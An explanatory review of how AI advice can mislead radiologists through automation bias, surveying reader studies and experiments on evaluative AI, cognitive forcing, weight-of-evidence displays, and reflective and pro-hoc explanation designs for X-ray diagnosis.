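# Helping Radiologists Check AI Advice: Evidence For and Against, and AI for Sub-tasks

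## What radiologists do and how AI advice can mislead them

Radiologists are doctors who specialise in interpreting images of the inside of the body, such as X-rays, computed tomography (CT), magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) and ultrasound, to find disease and follow its course. They write a report on each examination for the doctor who requested it. Software has helped them look for abnormalities for about thirty years. Engineers specified by hand the shapes and textures that older programs searched for, whereas current artificial intelligence (AI) learns such features from large collections of images (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement from five radiology societies). The US regulator's public list of AI-enabled medical devices passed 1,400 entries by the end of 2025, and radiology accounts for more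 of them than any other specialty (Elnaeem, 2026, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*).

Much of this software gives radiologists AI advice, which is a diagnosis, a score or a marked region for the case they are reading. Radiologists sometimes follow this advice when it is wrong. Researchers are looking for ways to help radiologists check the advice, or to give AI a smaller part of the job. Both efforts are easier to understand with some knowledge of what radiologists do.

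### One examination, from request to report

Suppose a family doctor sends a 64-year-old man for a chest CT scan. The request lists his symptoms, a persistent cough and some weight loss, and asks whether he could have lung cancer. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Standards for interpretation and reporting of imaging investigations* (2025), the current British standard, warns that a radiologist may misinterpret a scan if the referral is deficient or misleading.

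A radiologist then decides how to set up the scan to answer the question, and a radiographer usually carries it out. The hospital's image archive collects the pictures and puts the case on a radiologist's worklist, as *Artificial Intelligence for the Future Radiology Diagnostic Service* describes.

The radiologist starts with the man's history, but the request often leaves most of it out. Chendeb El Rai, Far and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow*, note that radiologists often have to piece the clinical context together from scattered, unstructured notes. In the 2018 edition of the same standards, the Royal College of Radiologists also asks them to consider laboratory results, tissue reports and relevant earlier scans of any type. For this man, the radiologist might find decades of smoking, a bout of tuberculosis in his twenties and a CT scan from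 three years ago. This is evidence gathering, which means collecting information relevant to the diagnosis before giving one.

The earlier scan may matter more than anything else in the file, because a nine-millimetre spot in the lung that looked the same three years ago is much less worrying than a new one. Finding the old scan is also evidence gathering. Measuring the spot on both scans is a sub-task, a bounded piece of work with a checkable result, while deciding what the change means is interpretation.

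Before any of that, the radiologist has to see the spot. *How visual search relates to visual diagnostic performance* summarises Nodine and Kundel's 1978 proposal that radiologists search an image in three phases. They first glance at the whole picture and compare it with a mental map of normal anatomy, then scan the places that look off, and finally make a decision. In some experiments, the first glance was enough for expert radiologists to correctly pick out abnormal images within about a quarter of a second. Beginners lack that first impression, so teachers often tell them to inspect the anatomy in a fixed order, though the evidence that this helps is thin. *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* cites a study in which students with such training looked at more of each chest X-ray than untrained students but interpreted the X-rays no better.

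*Volumetric image interpretation in radiology* adopts a framework by Van der Gijp and colleagues that divides interpretation into perception, analysis and synthesis. In perception, the radiologist notices the spot. In analysis, the radiologist describes its ragged edge and judges that it matters. In synthesis, the radiologist combines these findings with the smoking, the tuberculosis and the old scan to reach a diagnosis and advise on what to do next.

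The radiologist's last step is to write the report. Under the 2025 standard, the report sets out the relevant findings and then, in most cases, gives a short conclusion that answers the referrer's question with a single diagnosis or a ranked list of possible ones. Turning findings into text is a sub-task, but the conclusion is interpretation. The Royal College of Radiologists requires a named human author to review and approve anything AI contributes to the report.

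The two kinds of work overlap somewhat. Deciding which of forty earlier scans to open, or where the edge of a blurry lesion lies, takes a little interpretation. Mistakes in one kind of work can also carry over into the other. Elnaeem calls errors in automatic measurements dangerous because they look plausible. For example, a wrong diameter can look as ordinary as a correct one. The distinction still helps show where research has focused. Chendeb El Rai and colleagues divide the path from order to follow-up into nine stages, and researchers have concentrated on image interpretation and reporting, with much less work on the administrative stages.

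### What AI advice looks like and when it arrives

The simplest advice is a label. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) tested a commercial system that labelled each mammogram (breast X-ray) examination positive or negative and added markers to the image. Other systems give a score, such as the one in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, which rates suspicious regions from 1 to 100, where 100 is the highest likelihood of cancer. Systems often combine marks and scores by outlining regions of the breast and attaching a number to each. Some also add a saliency map, a coloured overlay of the areas that most influenced the output. A newer form of advice is draft report text written by large language models, the technology behind chatbots.

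When an AI system that marks suspicious regions leaves an image unmarked, this can also act as advice, because the radiologist may well conclude that there is nothing to find.

Advice also differs in when it reaches the radiologist. Brady and colleagues name four modes. In triage, software sorts the worklist before anyone opens the case, so that urgent scans come first. A first reader gives its output before the radiologist has looked, a concurrent reader during the search, and a second reader only after the radiologist has finished an unaided reading. A human-first protocol is a stricter version of second reading in which the radiologist must record a judgment before seeing any AI output and may then revise it.

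The order matters because a radiologist who has already committed to an answer can compare the advice with it, but this doesn't guarantee an independent check. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, a 2026 experiment, radiology residents (doctors in specialist training) reassessed their own mammogram readings after seeing AI output. Some changed a rating because the AI had highlighted something they had overlooked, which is what a second reader should do. Others changed a rating because they trusted the AI more than their own first judgment. That trust was the main reason residents gave when only their confidence changed.

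### Following and rejecting advice

Advice can be right or wrong and the clinician can follow it or reject it, which makes four outcomes.

| | Clinician follows the advice | Clinician rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **AI advice is right** | Correct reliance | Underreliance |
| **AI advice is wrong** | Overreliance | Correct rejection |

Overreliance means following wrong advice, and underreliance means rejecting correct advice. Much overreliance comes from automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over information that contradicts it. Brady and colleagues suspect that this bias gets worse when radiologists are tired or short-staffed. It may not be specific to machines. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether the experimenters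 attributed it to an AI or to a human expert.

Agreement with the AI in the table does not necessarily mean that the radiologist followed its advice. A radiologist who overlooks a tumour that the AI also missed might have overlooked it anyway. To tell whether the advice had an influence, a researcher needs to know how the radiologist would have done alone.

In a reader study, clinicians interpret a fixed set of images whose correct diagnoses the researchers already know from tissue samples or years of follow-up. Often the same clinicians read the same images twice, once with AI and once without. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues left six weeks between the two rounds, which gives readers time to forget the images.

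Two numbers usually summarise the result. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the reader correctly identifies. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom the reader correctly clears. Take a set of 75 women with breast cancer and 75 without. A reader who flags 60 of the women with cancer has a sensitivity of 80%, and one who wrongly flags 15 of the healthy women has a specificity of 80% as well. (A reader can push either number to 100% by flagging everybody or nobody, so neither means much without the other.)

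Reader studies use sets of images with far more disease than a clinic sees, because otherwise each reader would have to go through thousands of normal images to see a few dozen cancers. In the Swedish screening trial MASAI, which Sánchez reviews, radiologists found about five to six cancers per thousand women. But readers who know that half the cases in a study are cancers may not behave as they do at work.

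### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

The best-known demonstration of automation bias in radiology is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, May 2023). In the study, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with what they believed was an AI system. They assigned each mammogram a category from BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images that runs from normal to highly suggestive of cancer and helps doctors decide what to do next. The screen showed a suggested category and a heatmap that the radiologists could switch off.

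The experimenters chose the suggestions themselves, without using an AI. The suggestions were correct on all of the first ten mammograms, which gave readers reason to trust the system, but wrong on 12 of the remaining 40.

Inexperienced readers chose the correct category for 79.7% of mammograms when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced readers, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced readers. Experience helped, but even very experienced readers miscategorized more than half of the 12 misleading mammograms on average. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), the press release from the journal's publisher, reports that there were 11 inexperienced, 11 moderately experienced and only five very experienced readers.

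The raw percentages probably make this look more alarming than it is. Only exact BI-RADS categories counted as correct, so a reader who was off by one category scored the same as one who missed a cancer. The percentages also come from comparing mammograms with right suggestions against mammograms with wrong ones, so the gap includes both what readers gained from good advice and what they lost from bad advice. Sánchez adds that the AI's error rate far exceeds that of systems in clinical use and that no patient's care depended on the answers.

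The error rate deserves a little arithmetic. If a share *w* of suggestions is wrong, overall accuracy is

accuracy = (1 − *w*) × (accuracy with right advice) + *w* × (accuracy with wrong advice).

For the inexperienced readers, with *w* at 30% as in the last 40 mammograms, that comes to about 62%. With *w* at 5% it would be about 77%, even though readers were just as easily misled. So the experiment is good evidence that wrong advice can sway radiologists and poor evidence of how often it does so in a hospital. (The calculation assumes that readers would treat rare errors as they treated common ones. They might check less carefully if the system were nearly always right, in which case 77% is too generous.)

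Later work with real software supports the same conclusion for one type of error. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten British breast-screening readers interpret 60 examinations alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI system. For cancers the AI had failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% alone to 39% with the AI. Because the study compared readers with their own unaided work on the same images, it comes much closer to isolating overreliance. However, the researchers had deliberately filled the set with AI errors, and the sample of readers was small.

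When the AI made the opposite error and marked healthy breasts, Taib and colleagues found that specificity rose from 21% to 39%, which a simple account of automation bias wouldn't predict. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a trade report on the study, shows one normal mammogram on which the AI had marked three regions, with scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something on it when working alone, but only two did with the AI. Perhaps the low scores reassured them.

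False AI marks mislead some readers. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) tested nine readers who looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on brain scans. When the AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 23% of the scans unremarkable, compared with 63% without AI. Very experienced readers rated 63% unremarkable both with and without AI.

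Wrong advice can also affect what radiologists decide to do after reading an image. A 2026 simulation, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave residents wrong cancer-risk estimates from a language model. Their accuracy in assigning BI-RADS categories did not drop significantly, but their management decisions got significantly worse. In 19.4% of the cases in which they chose the correct category, they still changed the patient's management to fit the wrong estimate.

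AI advice can mislead radiologists in some cases without being harmful on balance. In MASAI, which randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to AI-supported or standard reading, sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Good advice on most cases can outweigh bad advice on a few, but the patients in those few cases are still worse off than they would have been with an unaided radiologist, which the average doesn't show.

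In the RSNA release, Dratsch suggested helping radiologists catch bad advice by showing them how confident the system is, teaching them how it reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions. Two other approaches change what the AI contributes.

One approach is to show evidence for and against a diagnosis. For the man with the cough, a ragged edge and growth since the last scan would suggest cancer, while calcium in the spot and his old tuberculosis would suggest a harmless scar. The radiologist weighs the two sides instead of accepting or rejecting a verdict. Some versions, known as reflective XAI (explainable AI), still give the AI's advice, with the evidence for and against it.

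The other response limits AI to sub-tasks and evidence gathering. Software finds the scan from three years ago, finds the history of tuberculosis in the notes, measures the spot on both dates and perhaps drafts the findings. The radiologist then interprets the evidence. A wrong diameter or an overlooked scan can still lead to a wrong diagnosis, but the software has not proposed a diagnosis for the radiologist to agree with.

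## Why show evidence for and against a diagnosis: the theory and its tests outside radiology

The main argument for showing users both sides of a case comes from Miller's (2023) *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI! Hypothesis-Driven Decision Support*. He asks readers to imagine two friends with good judgment. Bluster always gives an opinion, even a shaky one, and then the reasons for it. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you the evidence for and against it. Prudence does the same for any other option you raise, but never gives you an answer. Most AI decision support works like Bluster. Yet in a survey during one talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster, though the names may have influenced them.

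### What is wrong with recommending and then explaining

Users of early decision aids often relied on them too little or too much, although designers had assumed that users would consider each recommendation and follow the good ones. Researchers hoped that explainable AI would fix this by letting users judge the reasons for an answer. But many participants in experiments barely look at explanations, as Miller points out, and some who do become too confident in their decisions.

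Explanations also usually cover only the AI's own answer. Suppose software labels the spot in the 64-year-old man's lung as cancer, while the radiologist suspects an old tuberculosis scar. The explanation lists the evidence for cancer. A contrastive explanation adds reasons for choosing one answer over another, in this case cancer over a scar. Neither includes the evidence for a scar. Miller describes giving reasons only for the AI's answer as persuasion.

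He also objects that explaining the AI's output tells the radiologist what caused that output, when the radiologist wants to know what caused the spot. The radiologist now has to understand both the patient's condition and the software, and understanding the software doesn't necessarily help with the diagnosis.

Miller would rather have software support how experts already think. He starts from the philosopher Charles Peirce's account of abductive reasoning, in which a person notices something puzzling, thinks of possible causes, looks for evidence that supports or undermines them, and settles on the one that fits best. Research by the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues suggests that experts narrow the options by intuition and then consider the rest one at a time. In Rudolph's study of anaesthesiology residents, those who fixed on their first idea did badly, and those who kept an open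 mind about everything did little better. The residents who made the best decisions jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it.

So Miller doesn't want decision support to suppress intuition in favour of slow, structured thinking. That matters in radiology, where experts learn a good deal from their first glance at an image.

### How evaluative AI works

Evaluative AI is Miller's framework for this kind of support. The system may first narrow the options, for instance by highlighting every diagnosis that is nearly as probable as the most likely one, without showing the probabilities. The user then chooses a hypothesis, and the system shows evidence for and against it. The user can check other hypotheses the same way, in any order, and makes the final decision.

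Miller sketches a screen for skin lesions with seven possible diagnoses, three of them highlighted. The user selects basal cell carcinoma, a type of skin cancer. The lesion's position on the back, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding support that diagnosis, while its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. The screen does not show which diagnosis the system ranks highest.

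Highlighting three diagnoses is still a kind of advice, because if the right one isn't among them, the user may never look at it. Miller also says only that evaluative AI does not *necessarily* give recommendations, so some versions could. Researchers have since tried related designs with clinicians, including pro-hoc explanations, which replace the AI's answer with an explanation for each possible diagnosis, and the Judicial protocol, in which AI makes the case for two competing diagnoses.

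Miller admits that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too. He replies that evaluative AI gives users more control and follows a process they would use anyway. He doubts it will reduce mental effort and expects users to like it less than a simple recommendation. He therefore proposes it for infrequent medium- and high-stakes decisions that leave time to explore. This description fits a puzzling chest CT better than high-volume breast screening.

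### Cognitive forcing and reflection machines

Two related ideas are also meant to make users think for themselves. One, cognitive forcing, makes them think before they see advice. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) lists four ways to do this. The user may have to request the AI's recommendation, make a provisional decision first (as in a human-first protocol), wait 30 seconds, or work from an explanation without ever seeing the recommendation.

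In an experiment that Miller reviews, cognitive forcing reduced overreliance slightly but did not significantly improve performance, and participants disliked it. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, note that cognitive forcing also made people less likely to follow correct advice, which may be why performance didn't improve. Miller still counts cognitive forcing as Bluster, because it delays the AI's opinion but doesn't help the user with any other option.

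Reflection machines question a user's decision after it has been made. If the radiologist concludes that the spot is cancer, the system might ask how the calcium in it fits that diagnosis. The system doesn't have to offer its own diagnosis, so the radiologist has less to defer to. But if the system questions only decisions that differ from its own output, users will soon learn to treat a question as a correction.

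### Putting a number on evidence

Software that lists evidence for and against a diagnosis has to decide which side each finding belongs on and how much it counts. Le and colleagues use weight of evidence, a measure they trace to the statistician I. J. Good:

weight of evidence = log [ P(finding given hypothesis) / P(finding given not hypothesis) ]

A finding that is more common when the hypothesis is true than when it is false has a positive weight and counts for the hypothesis. If it is less common, its weight is negative and it counts against the hypothesis. If it is equally common either way, its weight is zero.

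The weight also shows how far the finding should move the user's opinion. Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing a finding equal the odds before it multiplied by the ratio in the formula. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the software can add up the weights of several findings.

Here is an invented example. Of the patients who arrive at a clinic with an injured elbow, 20% have a fracture, so the prior odds are 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. One patient's X-ray shows fluid in the joint, which occurs in 60% of patients with a fracture and 15% of those without, a ratio of 4. The patient can also straighten the arm fully, as can 30% of patients with a fracture and 60% of those without, a ratio of 0.5. Then

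posterior odds = 0.25 × 4 × 0.5 = 0.5,

and the probability of a fracture is 0.5 / 1.5, or about 33%. In logarithms to base 2, the fluid has a weight of +2 and the straight arm a weight of −1.

The evidence for a fracture can outweigh the evidence against it even when the patient probably doesn't have one, if fractures are uncommon to begin with. A user who compares only the two weights could easily get this wrong, so a display of evidence for and against a diagnosis should probably include the prior probability as well.

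The calculation also assumes that the findings are independent among patients with a fracture, and again among patients without one. Once we know whether the elbow is fractured, learning that there is fluid in the joint must not change the probability that the patient can straighten the arm. Real findings often violate this assumption because they share a cause. Suppose the software also lists swelling, with a ratio of 4, but swelling occurs in exactly the same patients as fluid in the joint. Swelling then adds no information. Fluid alone would raise the odds of a fracture from 0.25 to 1, a probability of 50%, but software that counts both findings would count the same evidence twice and raise the odds to 4, a probability of 80%.

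The remedy is to calculate the ratio for swelling only among patients who already have fluid in the joint, but this needs much more data as the list of findings grows. Le and colleagues used a simple model that assumes independence, though they say their method works with other probabilistic models. They also suggest that users adjust the weights themselves. For example, if the software has given weight to dense hair in a picture of a skin lesion, a clinician who notices can set that weight to zero.

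When there are several possible diagnoses, "not hypothesis" lumps all the others together. So the weight of a ragged edge as evidence for lung cancer depends on how common the alternatives, such as tuberculosis scars, are among the hospital's patients. A weight calculated in one hospital may be wrong in another.

Images are harder still, because the software first has to turn pixels into findings. In *Visual Evaluative AI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) built a tool that does this for skin lesions. The user uploads an image, picks one of seven diagnoses and sees which visual features count for or against it. One version uses named features, such as irregular streaks. Another finds its own features and labels them only by number, so the user has to work out what "Feature 3" means from five example images. On 140 test images, the models classified lesions about as well as the neural networks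 they were built on. But a model can reach the right diagnosis through features that a dermatologist would dismiss, and the researchers had not yet tested the tool on users.

### When people check advice

Vasconcelos and colleagues explain overreliance on AI as a choice, though not always a conscious one. A person with AI advice can do the task alone, check the advice or simply accept it. People weigh the effort of checking against the risk of accepting wrong advice, so they check more when checking takes less effort relative to doing the task themselves and when a right answer matters more to them. On this account, many earlier AI explanations failed to reduce overreliance because reading them took about as much effort as the task.

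The researchers tested the idea in five experiments with 731 online participants. In each task, participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw an explanation, usually a highlighted path to the exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

In small and medium-sized mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to overreliance. In the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, it reduced overreliance, presumably because following a path takes far less effort than solving one of these mazes. Participants relied on wrong suggestions more when the path was written out in words ("left, up, right") than when it was highlighted. In another version, the path turned blue where it went through a wall. Only 15 people saw this version, and none of them accepted a wrong suggestion. Paying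 participants 50 cents for each correct maze instead of one cent also reduced overreliance.

These explanations supported only the AI's answer, so evidence on both sides isn't always necessary. But errors are unusually easy to catch in a maze, because a path through a wall has to be wrong. Findings on a lung scan are rarely that conclusive. A ragged edge makes cancer more likely but doesn't prove it, and judging the edge takes much of the same skill as making the diagnosis. A longer list of evidence might even discourage people from checking, unless seeing both sides makes the AI's mistakes more obvious.

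### Two direct tests of evaluative AI

Le and colleagues asked 302 online participants to judge whether 12 houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. Participants saw six features of each house, such as its age and location. The AI gave the wrong price for half of the houses. One group saw the AI's answer and the weights of evidence behind it. Another saw only those weights. The evaluative AI group saw the weights for all three prices, also without the answer.

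| | AI's answer and its evidence | Evidence with the answer hidden | Evidence on all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Brier score (lower is better)** | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| **Overreliance** | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| **Underreliance** | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |

The Brier score measures accuracy as the average squared gap between participants' confidence and whether they were right. Someone who is always completely confident and always right scores 0, the best possible score. The evaluative AI group scored significantly better than both other groups, though by a small margin, and took no longer.

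The figures for overreliance are less favourable to evaluative AI than they look. Hiding the AI's answer reduced overreliance by about as much as hiding it and showing evidence on every price. The evidence on both sides therefore can't take the credit for the drop. Its benefit was that participants without the AI's answer rejected far fewer correct answers than they did when they saw only one set of weights. (In the groups that never saw the answer, overreliance just means giving the same wrong answer as the AI, which a random guesser would do a third of the time.)

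Whether this is a good trade depends on how often the AI is wrong. Compared with people who saw the AI's answer, the evaluative AI group was 20.6 percentage points less likely to share its wrong answers and 6.6 points less likely to share its right ones. If a share *w* of the AI's answers is wrong, evaluative AI comes out ahead only when

*w* × 20.6 > (1 − *w*) × 6.6,

which means that the AI has to be wrong more than about 24% of the time. The real threshold is probably higher, since someone who avoids the AI's wrong answer can still pick another wrong one. With an AI that errs in one case out of 20, evaluative AI would do more harm than good if people behaved as they did in this experiment. They might well behave differently with a more accurate AI, but the calculation shows why a test with 50% errors flatters any design that makes people less reliant.

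Le and colleagues asked another 95 participants to explain their choices in writing. Those shown evidence on all three prices used the evidence more often than the other groups did, and some noticed that two prices had similar support. But for one house, all the evidence favoured a medium price when the true price was high, and every participant chose medium. The weights came from the same model as the AI's answer, so when the model was wrong, the evidence could be wrong in the same direction. People can also often work out the AI's hidden answer by adding up the weights.

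*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no such gain in accuracy. In the experiment, 375 participants in Germany estimated how likely each of four people was to earn more than the median income. They had 20 facts about each person, including age, education and whether the person worked part-time. One group had no AI, and other groups saw the AI's estimate, the evidence, or both. The evaluative AI group instead had two buttons that revealed the evidence for and against a high income.

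The average Brier score was 0.200 without AI, 0.173 with the AI's estimate alone and 0.230 with evaluative AI. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, so they don't show that evaluative AI made people's estimates better or worse. The evaluative AI group took 52 seconds per estimate, compared with 41 seconds for each of the other two groups.

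About 63% of the evaluative AI group always opened the evidence both for and against, usually within a few seconds of each other. When they later explained their decisions, people in this group mentioned an average of 1.6 of the 20 facts, compared with 3.1 for people without AI. Kornowicz concludes that the evaluative AI group engaged with the evidence only superficially and may have handed some of their thinking to the AI. That is plausible, although people who had used an AI may have written about the AI instead of the facts.

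### Explanations that answer a likely mistake

Evidence can also teach people something they can use when the AI is wrong or absent. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*. Their 628 online participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictional people such as Natalie, 62, who wanted to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI suggested pilates for her. Participants given a contrastive explanation read that many people would choose resistance training for her, but that pilates does more for flexibility. A one-sided explanation gave only the reasons for pilates.

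Participants did five tasks alone, then 14 with their assigned support (or none), then five more alone. The simulated AI's suggestions were right about 71% of the time. When they were wrong, participants followed them 58% of the time with either kind of explanation, so contrastive explanations were no better than one-sided ones at helping people resist bad advice. But they did improve people's own skills. On the last five tasks, after adjusting for earlier performance, participants who had seen contrastive explanations were right 47% of the time, compared with 39% after one-sided explanations and 32% without AI. The experiment doesn't show how long the improvement lasts.

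These explanations compared two options but always argued for the AI's choice, so they are not evidence for and against in Miller's sense. Whenever the AI was wrong, the alternative in the explanation was also wrong, and usually less appealing. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that participants settled for the better of two bad choices.

Another group chose an exercise before seeing the AI's suggestion, then read an explanation of why the suggestion was better than their choice. Their overreliance was 59%, no lower than in the other groups, although deciding first had reduced overreliance in earlier experiments. The researchers think a direct critique of someone's choice may be persuasive enough to cancel the benefit of deciding first. Reflection machines could have the same problem.

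### Checking an AI against its sources

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) looked at evidence that people can check for themselves. In the experiment, 208 online participants each judged eight claims with the help of an AI that labelled the claim true or false and stated how certain it was. The AI was wrong about half of the claims. Some participants also read an explanation of the verdict or of the AI's uncertainty. Everyone could open the two documents the AI had used and had to decide whether to use its verdict or do more research.

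Participants used the AI's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong. Neither kind of explanation significantly changed how often they used the verdict. They reported relying on the documents in 68% of their decisions, more than on anything else. 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim.

That last figure is almost the same as the 63% in Kornowicz's experiment. Warren and colleagues present their figure as a sign of how much people valued the evidence, while Kornowicz treats the 63% as a sign of shallow engagement. Opening a document doesn't prove that someone has thought about it, so neither figure alone is strong evidence for either reading. The difference between groups in who opened every document is more revealing. Of the participants without an explanation, 83% did so, compared with 55% to 57% of those with one, so explanations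 seem to have replaced some of the checking.

Every group had the documents, so the experiment cannot show that the documents reduced overreliance. An earlier fact-checking experiment, which Buçinca and colleagues cite, comes closer to a direct test. Its participants relied less on a language model's wrong answers when they saw both why a claim might be true and why it might be false.

### Why the results differ

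The experiments used different tasks, and they also gave participants very different chances of noticing that the AI was wrong.

| Experiment | How often the AI was wrong | Could participants see its answer? | What could reveal an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vasconcelos and colleagues, mazes | 20% | Yes | A path through a wall |
| Le and colleagues, house prices | 50% | Not in the evaluative AI group | Similar evidence for two prices |
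| Kornowicz, incomes | About 25% | Not in the evaluative AI group | Strong evidence on the other side |
| Buçinca and colleagues, exercise | About 29% | Yes | Very little, since the alternative was also wrong |
| Warren and colleagues, fact-checking | 50% | Yes | A document that contradicted the AI |

The two direct tests of evaluative AI had different results partly because they used different tasks. Le and colleagues gave people six features and three possible answers. Kornowicz gave participants 20 facts and only two possible answers, high or low income, so the evidence against a high income was the same as the evidence for a low one, and looking at a second hypothesis added nothing. Kornowicz's AI was also not much better than the participants, 44% of whom beat it without help, so there was less to gain from using it well.

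The experiment may also have missed a small benefit by chance. The gain in accuracy that Le and colleagues found was small, and Kornowicz planned the sample to detect a medium-sized effect. Still, evaluative AI had the worst average score of the five groups, which would be surprising if it helped.

Where the evidence comes from may matter more than how it is laid out. The weights for house prices and the evidence about incomes came from the models participants were supposed to check, and such evidence tends to be wrong when the model is wrong. The fact-checking documents existed before the AI read them, so they could contradict it. In radiology, an earlier scan can also contradict the AI, but a list of features the AI extracted from the new scan is less likely to do so.

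Hiding the AI's answer seems to reduce overreliance, at least in the house-price experiment, but it also makes people reject some correct answers. When errors are easy to see, as in the mazes, people can catch them even if the AI's answer is shown. None of the experiments varied the quality of the evidence and the visibility of the answer independently, so none can separate all these factors.

### What lay participants can show about clinicians

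Online experiments let researchers assign hundreds of people to different designs, which is hard to do with radiologists. These experiments can show that a design fails even under favourable conditions, or that a mechanism exists, such as people checking more when checking is easy. But they are a poor guide to the size of an effect in a hospital.

Unlike these participants, clinicians know which evidence matters, so they may be better at dismissing a misleading feature. They also have more at stake than a bonus of a few pounds, and the maze experiments suggest that people check more when a right answer is worth more. But they have less time to check each case, and wrong advice can still mislead experienced radiologists. Buçinca and colleagues note that experts in earlier studies often relied on AI much as non-experts did.

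Expertise can also lead people to rely on AI too little. Le and colleagues cite research on chest X-rays in which radiologists who made their own decision first were less likely to use AI advice, even though the AI was more accurate than they were. A design that reduces reliance on AI could harm these radiologists' decisions more than those of members of the public who know little about house prices.

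Radiologists can also check the evidence against the image. If they read that a ragged edge counts for cancer, they can see whether the edge is ragged. The participants who learned that a house's location counted against a high price couldn't visit the house, so they could judge only whether the evidence sounded convincing.

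## For-and-against evidence tested on clinicians reading X-rays

Federico Cabitza and colleagues at the University of Milano-Bicocca tested three ways of showing clinicians evidence for and against a diagnosis. In each experiment, 16 clinicians decided whether 18 spinal X-rays showed a fractured vertebra.

The researchers call their general approach frictional AI, meaning decision support that deliberately leaves users some of the thinking. In *Never tell me the odds*, Cabitza, Natali and colleagues (2024) take the idea partly from the design writer Donald Norman, who warned that people can stop paying attention when a tool is too easy to use. The term covers software that offers several possible answers or declines to answer, argues for opposing answers, waits until the user has decided, or shows similar past cases. It also covers Miller's evaluative AI.

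### Reflective XAI

Reflective XAI shows the AI's advice with a reason to trust it and a reason to doubt it. Suppose the AI labels an X-ray "no fracture" and shows a saliency map of the areas that most influenced this answer. The software then finds two very similar X-rays that the AI had earlier labelled "no fracture", one correctly and one where it missed a fracture. The clinician sees both, each with its own saliency map, and is told which one the AI got right. If the new X-ray looks more like the one with the missed fracture, the clinician has a reason to look again.

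So the evidence is about how reliable the AI is on X-rays like this one. It is only indirectly about the patient's spine, whereas Miller's lists of findings are about the diagnosis itself.

*Let Me Think!* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023) tested the design on 16 orthopaedists, both specialists and residents. They gave a diagnosis after seeing the AI's advice and its saliency map, then saw the two similar cases and could change their diagnosis. They changed only about 4% of their diagnoses, roughly a dozen of 288. More of these changes were from right to wrong than from wrong to right, so accuracy fell slightly, though not by a statistically significant amount. The more experienced clinicians made a disproportionate share of the harmful changes.

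The experienced clinicians nevertheless rated the similar cases as more useful than the less experienced clinicians did. They also became slightly more confident after seeing the cases, while the less experienced clinicians tended to lose confidence.

One reason for the poor result may be that the display always shows one past case the AI got right and one it got wrong. A clinician sees the same mixture whether the AI is nearly always right about such X-rays or wrong half the time. The mixture is equally probable whether the current advice is right or wrong, so its weight in the weight-of-evidence formula is zero. The clinician can learn only from how closely each past X-ray resembles the new one, which is difficult to judge when the software has picked both because they look like it.

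The researchers appear to have set the AI's accuracy at about 78%, the average for 16 expert readers in an earlier experiment, which would make it right on 14 of the 18 X-rays. Clinicians who had accepted its advice on one of those 14 could only do worse by changing their answer. Showing how often the AI had been right on, say, the 20 most similar X-rays with the same label would have given clinicians reason to doubt the AI more on some X-rays than on others.

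### Pro-hoc explanations

In the pro-hoc design, a human-first protocol, the clinician records a diagnosis and the AI never gives one. The software then shows three past X-rays with their confirmed diagnoses. Two are the most similar X-rays with the clinician's diagnosis, and the third is the most similar one with the opposite diagnosis. For example, a clinician who answers "fracture" sees two X-rays with a fracture and one without.

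To find them, the software represents each X-ray as a list of numbers and compares the lists by cosine similarity:

similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|).

Here *a* · *b* is the sum of the products of numbers in the same position in the two lists, and |*a*| and |*b*| are the lengths of the lists as vectors. The result is 1 when the lists have the same proportions. Cabitza and colleagues chose this measure because, in an earlier study, it agreed best with people's ratings of similarity.

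Two of the example X-rays show how the design can help. Each had a hard-to-spot fracture at the upper front corner of a vertebra. For each, the software found a past X-ray with the same kind of fracture in the same place, which showed the clinician where to look and what to look for.

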